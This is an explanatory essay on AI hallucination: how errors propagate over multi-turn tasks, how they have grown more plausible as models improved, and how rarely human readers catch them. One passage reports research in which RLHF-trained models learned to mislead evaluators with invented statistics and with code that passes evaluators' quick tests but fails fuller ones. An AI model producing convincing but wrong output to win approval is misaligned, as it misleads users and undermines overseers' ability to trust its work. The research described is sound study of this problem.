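| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers whose support the model rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
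| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

The error rates don't show how accurate the models are in general. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to say "no" would get nearly all the questions about primes wrong. The second column has a similar weakness, because the right answer to a question such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" was always "no". The averages also combine very different results. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flight connections in 2023, but only 37% of its false factors.

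Better evidence comes from changing when the model commits to an answer. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-3.5's error rate fell from 60% to 9%. The instruction helped less on questions that combined three problems, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still got wrong more than half the time.

Many current models reason before they answer, so a wrong first word is less of a danger than it was in 2023. But an error partway through the reasoning can also lead to more errors. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from a city that had only two, then invented a third to match. An explanation that agrees with the error also removes a contradiction that might have alerted the reader.

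### Hallucinations over three turns

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, published in February 2026, to measure hallucination in conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

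For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims from each reply, as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. The judging program searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the full text of likely sources, including PDFs.
3. It decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

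Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole reply. It counts the reply as a hallucination if the code installs or imports software that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist.

To test the judge, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of references and 88% of content. The postgraduates had agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content.

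The table shows the hallucination rates, averaged over the three turns, for the two models that the researchers tested with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, without → with web search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
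| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Web search helped a lot in research and medicine, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming. These rates are much higher than people should expect in everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and their judge rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it or any detail of the citation is wrong. The average also combines a share of replies, for programming, with shares of claims for the other fields. All the models date from the second half of 2025.

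Fan and colleagues plot the rate by turn but don't list the values. It rises over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and falls in programming. They attribute the rise to error propagation, because they often saw the same wrong citation in several replies. In the research conversations, however, most wrong references from the first reply did not reappear in later ones. The share that did ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 3.9% (10 of 256).

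An early error can affect later replies without reappearing in them, so this count may miss some of its effects. But the questions also changed from turn to turn. In the legal conversations, the simulated user was instructed to ask specific follow-up questions that build on the discussion, which may lead to less familiar material. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models struggled more with obscure but real artworks and papers than with invented ones, which they more often declined to discuss. Harder follow-up questions could therefore raise the hallucination rate even if the first reply had no errors.

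The programming results fit this explanation. Those conversations often began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to make errors. Separating propagation from difficulty would require asking the same follow-up question after a correct first reply and after a wrong one, which HalluHard doesn't do.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

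HalluHard gives stronger evidence about which kind of error remains after a web search. The table shows its results for research questions. I calculated the last column by subtracting reference failures from all hallucinations, which leaves claims that correctly cite a real work but misreport its contents.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
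| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |

Web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but only slightly reduced the number of claims whose reference was sound but didn't support them. It roughly halved the share of such claims for Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues think the models differed because Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Paper titles also appear all over the web, but the details are usually only in the full text, so a model is more likely to have learned a paper's title than its findings.

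### Filling a model's history with errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested error propagation directly by altering the earlier answers shown to a model as its own. The task was simple, so that neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could explain a failure. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

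The researchers score each turn by whether the new total follows from the total the model last reported. If the model reported 50 when the true total was 60, and the next word is worth −8, an answer of 42 counts as correct for that turn. Old mistakes don't count against the model again, so a falling score means that it is making new ones.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning before answering, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

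To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but not histories containing errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, yet their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. This may be because larger models are better at continuing patterns in the context, which helps when the prompt contains good examples but also makes them more likely to continue a pattern of mistakes.

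Qwen3 models trained to think before answering avoided the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than continue the text, and that the models approach each turn afresh because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Telling other models to reason step by step did not prevent the decline.

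Deleting old turns from the context helped models that don't think first, but this remedy suits the running-total task because the model needs only the latest figure. Telling models to recheck their work helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

A wrong total is a procedural mistake, not an invented fact, so these results may not fully apply to factual writing. The researchers also read records of failed runs from more realistic agent tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on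 the researchers' reading of each failure, and a repeated action is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Whether thinking first prevents errors

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of thinking on a wider range of tasks. They used small worlds in which a program tracks the exact state, so it can mark every answer automatically. One world is a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods, another is a chess game, and the third is a long record of commands typed into a computer. The models answered questions about what is present, what happened earlier, what would happen next, and what they cannot know.

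| Task and model | Error rate without thinking | With a medium amount of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, cause-and-effect questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Grid, cause-and-effect questions: GPT-5.5 | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| Chess, all questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess, all questions: GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Computer record, all questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 17.8% |
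| Computer record, all questions: GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.9% |

Thinking almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors in chess, but it did not help either model predict the effects of actions in the grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did even worse in the grid with the maximum amount of thinking, at 27.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate events. In HalluHard's results for law, turning on thinking cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46.4% to between 25.7% and 33.5%, depending on the amount, but Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

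These findings are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues, who measured whether past errors cause new ones. HalluWorld measures all errors, whatever their cause. A model that thinks before answering may be unaffected by its earlier mistakes and still wrongly predict which tiles will flood.

Thinking models also struggle when they have to build on their own conclusions. In *TurnBench-MS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which the player must find a three-digit code by testing guesses against several checkers. Each checker applies a hidden rule and returns only "pass" or "fail". The researchers recorded what happened after a model first drew a wrong conclusion about a rule.

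| Model | First errors that were never put right | Games won when an error persisted | Games won with no error or after fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 53% | 32% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 13% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 13% | 85% |

All but GPT-4.1 are thinking models. In most of the uncorrected cases, the model never returned to the rule. DeepSeek-R1, for example, drew no further conclusion about the rule after 86% of its first errors. Harder games probably cause both more lasting errors and more losses, so the errors may not account for the whole difference in games won.

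Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report that a model's chance of staying wrong rises from about 65–70% in the first round after an error to nearly 100% by the fifth. They take this to mean that a model loses the ability to recover. But the later figures include only cases where the model was still wrong in the previous round. If models fix the easy errors first, the remaining errors will be harder to fix, so the chance of staying wrong will rise even if a model's ability to recover doesn't change.

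### How errors add up over 100 steps

Suppose an agent has a chance p of getting each step right, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. If p is 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the chance of an error-free run falls to a given level s:

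H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 138 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a single question can therefore make a large difference to a long task.

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens to a 100-step task when these assumptions change.

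| Assumption | Chance that no error remains | Average number of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 1% error rate | 37% | 1.0 |
| The error rate rises to 5% after the first error | 37% | 2.5 |
| The error rate is 0% in half the runs and 2% in the other half | 57% | 1.0 |
| The error rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% as the task gets longer | 13% | 2.0 |
| The rate is 1%, but the model corrects half its errors at once | 61% | 0.5 |
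| The rate is 1%, but the model corrects nine in ten at once | 90% | 0.1 |

Self-conditioning tends to add errors to runs that already contain one. It doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first error. Runs with at least one error average 1.6 errors if the error rate stays at 1%, but 3.9 if it rises to 5% after the first error. Someone who finds one error in a run with self-conditioning should therefore expect to find more.

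When errors cluster in certain runs because some tasks are harder, more of the other runs are error-free. Correction has the largest effect, whether the model or an outside program finds the error, but it has to happen before later steps use the wrong result. Some uncorrected errors do little harm. For example, a misspelled name in step 12 may not affect any later step.

### Why errors spread in some tasks and not others

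Zhao and colleagues found that a false birth date at the start of a biography made almost no difference to the accuracy of the rest. The claims in a biography are nearly independent, so this result need not contradict the evidence from tasks. In the code-breaking game, a wrong conclusion about one rule can eliminate the right code, and it makes every later deduction that relies on it unsound.

Dependence between steps is only part of the explanation. In the running-total task, the model could still add the next number correctly to a wrong total, yet it made more new errors when the history contained many old ones. The number of earlier errors may matter, since Zhao and colleagues altered one sentence, whereas Sinha and colleagues altered as many as all of the earlier answers. A closer comparison would require a biography with many false earlier sentences.

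HalluWorld provides some evidence on whether errors become more common late in a session. Liu and colleagues divided each run through the grid into fifths and asked questions along the way. For the typical model, the error rate rose by 6.6 percentage points from each fifth to the next. It rose by 6.5 points in worlds with many rooms to keep track of, and hardly changed in worlds that tested memory or uncertainty. It fell by 1.0 point in worlds that tested perception and by 1.8 in those that tested cause and effect, where seeing more of the world helped. The overall rise is larger than the rise in any one kind of world, so part of it may come from a change in the mix of questions during the runs.

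Errors therefore become more frequent late in some sessions but not in others. An increase is most likely when the model has more and more to keep track of, or when the questions move towards obscure details. Errors may not increase when the work narrows to a small, well-defined problem, as in the programming conversations.

In a long report, some parts may depend on earlier ones and others may not. In a set of summaries of unrelated court cases, an error in the first summary has little effect on the tenth. In a market forecast, an invented figure for this year's sales could affect the growth rate, the five-year projection and the recommendation to invest. Each of those steps could follow correctly from the one before, so the only way to find the error would be to check the original sales figure.

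## How errors changed from nonsense to plausible detail as models improved

Premise 2 implies that recent models' errors are more plausible than those of older models. The best-known failures since 2018 fit this pattern, and two experiments on models released between 2020 and 2023 support it. The leading models of late 2026 make far fewer factual errors, but researchers have much better measurements of how many errors remain than of how noticeable they are.

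### From detached translations to misreported papers

Researchers used the word "hallucination" for translation software before chatbots became popular. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that leading systems could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material", and that a simple search could find them. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied detached translations, which have no connection in meaning with the source sentence, and oscillatory ones, which repeat the same phrase, much like the loops in some of Llama 2's biographies. They showed that particular kinds of noise in the training data could produce both types.

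Any reader can see the repetition, but some early errors were already subtle for the people most likely to meet them. A translation unrelated to its source is obvious to someone who knows both languages, but many people use translation software because they can't read the source. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* gives an example that bears no resemblance to its source sentence but is fluent enough to look nearly flawless to anyone who hadn't seen the original. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that neural systems usually write more fluently than the statistical ones they replaced, which makes their hallucinations more likely to misinform users.

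In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a set of nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense. It gave a date for when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Douglas Hofstadter*, a page of excerpts from the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that the prompt was partly responsible. GPT-3 could reject absurd questions and still answer sensible ones when the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real".

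Commenters on the post found this remedy unreliable. In one test, GPT-3 also said "yo be real" to the sensible question of who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. Another commenter argued that the instruction made the task much easier, because it might raise the expected share of nonsense questions from about one in 10,000 to one in three. A third reported that ChatGPT, then new, handled nonsense questions without the instruction. Readers did not need to look anything up to see that a claim about Egypt crossing a bridge was wrong.

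Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, made errors that were harder to see. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) describes it as a set of six models with up to 120 billion parameters, intended for scientific work such as summarising publications and annotating proteins. The public demo lasted three days. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) called its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that Galactica wrote authoritative-sounding articles with no research behind them, and that some of its citations named real authors but linked to papers that did not exist. Experts exposed the fabrications quickly, but other readers would have had to look up the papers to find them.

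By February 2026, when Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, some errors could pass a check that the cited paper existed. In their SimpleQA example, the model cited a real paper correctly but misstated its contents.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* suggests which errors remain when models know most of a subject. The five models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Their errors clustered in questions about changing science and questions that required Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability in the light of new information. In an invented example of the second kind, two parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene, and a child who inherits two faulty copies becomes ill in infancy. The chance that their healthy adult son is a carrier is 2/3, because his good health rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, and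 two of the remaining three make him a carrier. It is easy to overlook the information about his health and answer 1/2.

On the hardest questions, models from different developers gave the same wrong answers. But the test was multiple-choice, and examiners write the wrong options to be plausible. These results therefore show which questions models still get wrong, but they don't show that the models' own errors have become more convincing.

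### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

A few famous failures can't establish a trend, because people tend to remember the strangest ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) systematically compared successive models, 32 in all, released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and 12 BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some had only been pretrained, while others had also been post-trained.

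The models did five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as extracting the domain from an email address or rescheduling an agenda

The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In one study, human participants estimated what percentage of people would get each question wrong, and the researchers used these estimates to calibrate difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. In another study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct.

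Larger models with post-training gave more correct answers, and changes in wording affected them less. But they avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. As a result, the share of responses that were either correct or avoidant was lower than in models without post-training. Human checkers often overlooked the errors on difficult questions. However easy the questions were, the models still made some errors, and people could not reliably spot them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions, after science scores were adjusted for lucky guesses.

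Zhou and colleagues counted as "avoidant" not only refusals and excuses but any output that wasn't an answer. A model without post-training may simply continue the text, so part of the fall in avoidance came from models learning to respond to questions at all, which doesn't necessarily mean they became less cautious. Still, neither a refusal nor an irrelevant continuation looks like an answer to the reader. When plausible wrong answers replace them, more errors get past the reader, even if each wrong answer is no more convincing than an older model's.

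These models are now outdated, but soon after publication Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They describe these examples as anecdotal. Newer models do not always decline fewer questions. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini unless it was told to guess. How often a model declines now seems to depend more on how its developer trains it than on its size or release date.

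### How training on human approval can hide errors

Zhou and colleagues compared models that differed in several ways at once. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after one stage of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, the model can get higher predicted ratings by making errors of that kind.

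The experiment used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One, based on Llama 2, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it with ratings of similar arguments and another with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short programs. The researchers had found that human evaluators usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set.

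They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. None of the judges knew which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
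|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise, and the errors themselves must have become more convincing.

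Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain their higher error rates either. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the increase did not come from a few easily misled people.

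The outputs suggest some reasons. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

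The three-minute limit affects how far these results generalize. Most people need about fifteen minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. An expert with an afternoon would catch more errors. But few people spend that long checking a long AI-written report, and the ratings that developers collect often come from quick judgements too.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. So the harm comes from rewarding approval where it differs from truth, not from reinforcement learning itself. A developer can check a sum automatically and reward only the right result, but a market analysis may have no answer key, and the easiest thing to reward is someone's impression of its quality. The study used small, older models, so it can't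 show how large the effect is in today's leading models, which also learn from other kinds of reward.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The most widely used current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model can answer or decline each question. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

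Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, not how often its answers are false. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of 100 questions, it failed to answer 46 correctly, and 88% of those 46 is about 40 wrong answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the 88% as a share of all answers, which is more than double the true share.

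The table converts the published rates into shares of all questions. I calculated the last column, as well as the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2, which I derived from its accuracy and net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 88% | about 40% |
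| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most about 66% | 4% | at most about 4% |

The limit on the Gemini 4 models' accuracy also follows from the net scores. The three highest are 67, 65 and 64, all from Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and more than about 66% correct answers would have displaced one of them. Fable 5.2 therefore answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but it also gives at least three times as many wrong answers. Its results include a fallback mechanism that can pass messages flagged for safety to a different Claude model.

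In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out in its net score. By contrast, some very small models have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on an earlier version, at 1%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

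GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on the original test shortly before the change of version, with 44 to Fable 5.1's 43. A net score of 44 doesn't reveal a hallucination rate, since it could mean 44% right and none wrong, or 72% right and 28% wrong. OpenAI publishes a hallucination rate, but it isn't comparable with these scores. At Astra's launch, the company gave a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company then revised the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it kept changing them afterwards. The first pair implies that hallucinations fell by about two-thirds, and the second that they fell by almost four-fifths.

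These results go against premise 1 for later models. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, the best models answer most of a harder set of questions correctly. Google's models also show that the decline in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found was not permanent. Gemini 3 Pro almost always guessed when it lacked the answer, and the two Gemini 4 models almost never do.

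AA-Omniscience does not measure how plausible the remaining errors are, because it counts a wrong date the same whether or not a reader would suspect it. Some testers of longer work now look for errors that other checks miss. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks, based on one by the legal software company Harvey, in which judges mark each document against a list of criteria. The latest version also compares each document with its source files and gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination. The new rule implies that a document can meet every criterion and still contain a serious falsehood, but Artificial Analysis does not report how often this happens.

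### Why visible errors disappear first

Selection should make later models' errors more plausible, even if nobody intends it. Developers look at a model's output, or pay others to, and then train the model to avoid the faults they find. An error that evaluators miss is not penalised, and may even be rewarded if it makes the answer look more complete. After many rounds, the errors that remain are mostly ones that evaluators overlook. Wen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it.

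Another possible cause, besides selection, is that models learn form more easily than arbitrary detail. Obvious errors would then become rarer even if nobody rated any answers. If this were the only cause, subtle errors would also decline, but more slowly. Selection is more worrying because it can make subtle errors more common, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where wrong answers became more convincing without becoming fewer.

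The argument is weaker where evaluators have an answer key. A wrong birthday looks plausible, but a test that lists the right date will catch it, and developers can then train the model to decline to answer. Tests like AA-Omniscience select against such subtle errors. They do much less to prevent a misread clause in a private contract or an unsupported sentence on page 20 of a report, because no test lists the right answer for those.

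An invented example shows the effect on readers. Suppose an old model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in a set of documents, while a new model makes 5 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones in the same set. Suppose also that readers catch 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, whichever model made them.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 20 | −80% |
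| Obvious errors missed | 4 | 0.25 | −94% |
| Subtle errors missed | 14 | 10.5 | −25% |
| All errors missed | 18 | 10.75 | −40% |
| Overall catch rate | 82% | 46% | −36 points |

The number of errors falls by 80%, but the number that readers miss falls by only 40%, from 18 to about 11. Readers' overall catch rate drops from 82% to 46%, although they are as good as before at finding each kind of error. Anyone who judged the new model by the errors that readers reported would count 82 for the old model and 9 for the new one, and conclude that the new one was almost nine times as reliable, when it is less than twice as reliable measured by the errors that readers miss.

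### Whether fewer errors still leave readers better off

In this example, the new model is still safer, because readers miss 11 errors with it and 18 with the old one. This is true no matter how much more harm subtle errors do than obvious ones, because readers miss fewer of both kinds.

Readers would have to check far less before they missed more errors with the new model than with the old one. With full checking, they catch about 9 of the new model's 20 errors. To miss more than the 18 they missed with the old model, they would have to catch fewer than 2, a drop of nearly four-fifths. If they stopped checking altogether, they would miss all 20.

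The new model is worse only if the number of subtle errors rises, not just their share of the total. The older experiments found such increases. In Wen and colleagues' study, the models were wrong about as often as before, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, wrong answers replaced evasions. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers have become less common. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 12% of a harder set. Even if readers missed all of Fable's errors, they would accept fewer wrong answers than with Gemini 3 Pro, unless they caught more than 70% of Gemini's errors. For short factual questions, the fall in errors probably outweighs any rise in plausibility. Nobody has made the same comparison for long documents.

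If readers rely on two-thirds more documents because the model has improved, the total number of missed errors returns to about 18. Each document is still safer than before, but an organisation that uses the model for everything may have more false statements in its files.

Counting missed errors also assumes that people would have used the old model's documents. A reader who finds 82 mistakes will probably throw the documents away, and the 18 missed errors then do no harm. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that early models failed so often at simple sums that nobody used them for addition, and that people began to rely on models as calculators only when the answers were usually right. A reader who finds 9 mistakes in the new model's documents may correct them and send the rest on with 11 errors remaining. Whether that reader is better off depends on what would have replaced the old model's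 rejected draft. If a person would have written the report instead, those 11 errors should be compared with the errors in that person's report.

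## Why readers miss plausible errors

Readers who judge an AI-written answer from its text alone miss most of the plausible errors in it. The invented comparison of an old and a new model assumed that readers catch 30% of subtle errors, and two studies of real model errors found rates of 26% and 37%. Readers can catch even fewer when an AI assistant helps them. These findings support premise 3 for errors that are hard to see, but the evidence about errors near the end of a long document is indirect.

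### How many errors people catch unaided

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) measured how well 137 trainee general practitioners at four Chinese hospitals could spot ChatGPT-4o's mistakes. The researchers gave the model 386 questions from a 2024 medical exam. Senior doctors judged 312 answers right and 74 wrong, and found flawed explanations behind 13 of the right ones. The trainees then judged a selection in which half the answers were wrong. They worked in group sessions so that they could not look anything up.

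The typical trainee accepted 86% of the correct answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 55%, while a trainee who accepted everything would have scored 50%.

The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart regardless of how trusting they are:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The trainees averaged a d′ of 0.39. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all would have a d′ of 0, and someone who accepted 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones would have a d′ of about 2.

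The trainees were worse at finding errors in clinical cases than in the sections that tested knowledge, even though they judged the cases more strictly. ChatGPT-4o also did worst on the cases, where expert review found only 44.2% of its answers correct. The trainees were therefore least able to find errors in the section where errors were most common.

Final-year medical students did about as well with an older model. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, 148 students judged GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios. Five of the answers were wrong. For the typical scenario, 56% of the students judged the answer correctly.

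The participants in these tests knew they were looking for errors, and errors were far more common than in most AI-written documents. Both should have made errors easier to catch than in ordinary reading. But the trainees, unlike ordinary readers, couldn't consult a source, which is often the only way to expose a subtle error.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* compared subtle and obvious errors. Its 419 participants rated genuine answers most accurate, answers with a minor hallucination next, and answers with a major hallucination least accurate.

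### What readers take as a sign of error

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. The researchers sorted 96 useful comments into two groups. Just over half described an impression of the answer itself, most often that it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Others in this group said it was too long, too general or lacked sources. The remaining 46% mentioned some kind of checking.

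Of the comments about checking, 70% mentioned another source, such as a textbook or the professor's slides. The rest involved going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Only about a third of all the useful comments mentioned an outside source. Students were describing what they believe they do, and nobody tested whether their methods worked. But most of the impressions they listed would expose an obvious error and miss a subtle one. For example, a wrong settlement figure in a well-organised paragraph is neither illogical nor too general, and a claim with an invented citation doesn't appear to lack a source.

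### What happened when people had an AI assistant

One response to weak human checking is to give the checker an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this with 416 people recruited online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, led the study, with co-authors from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

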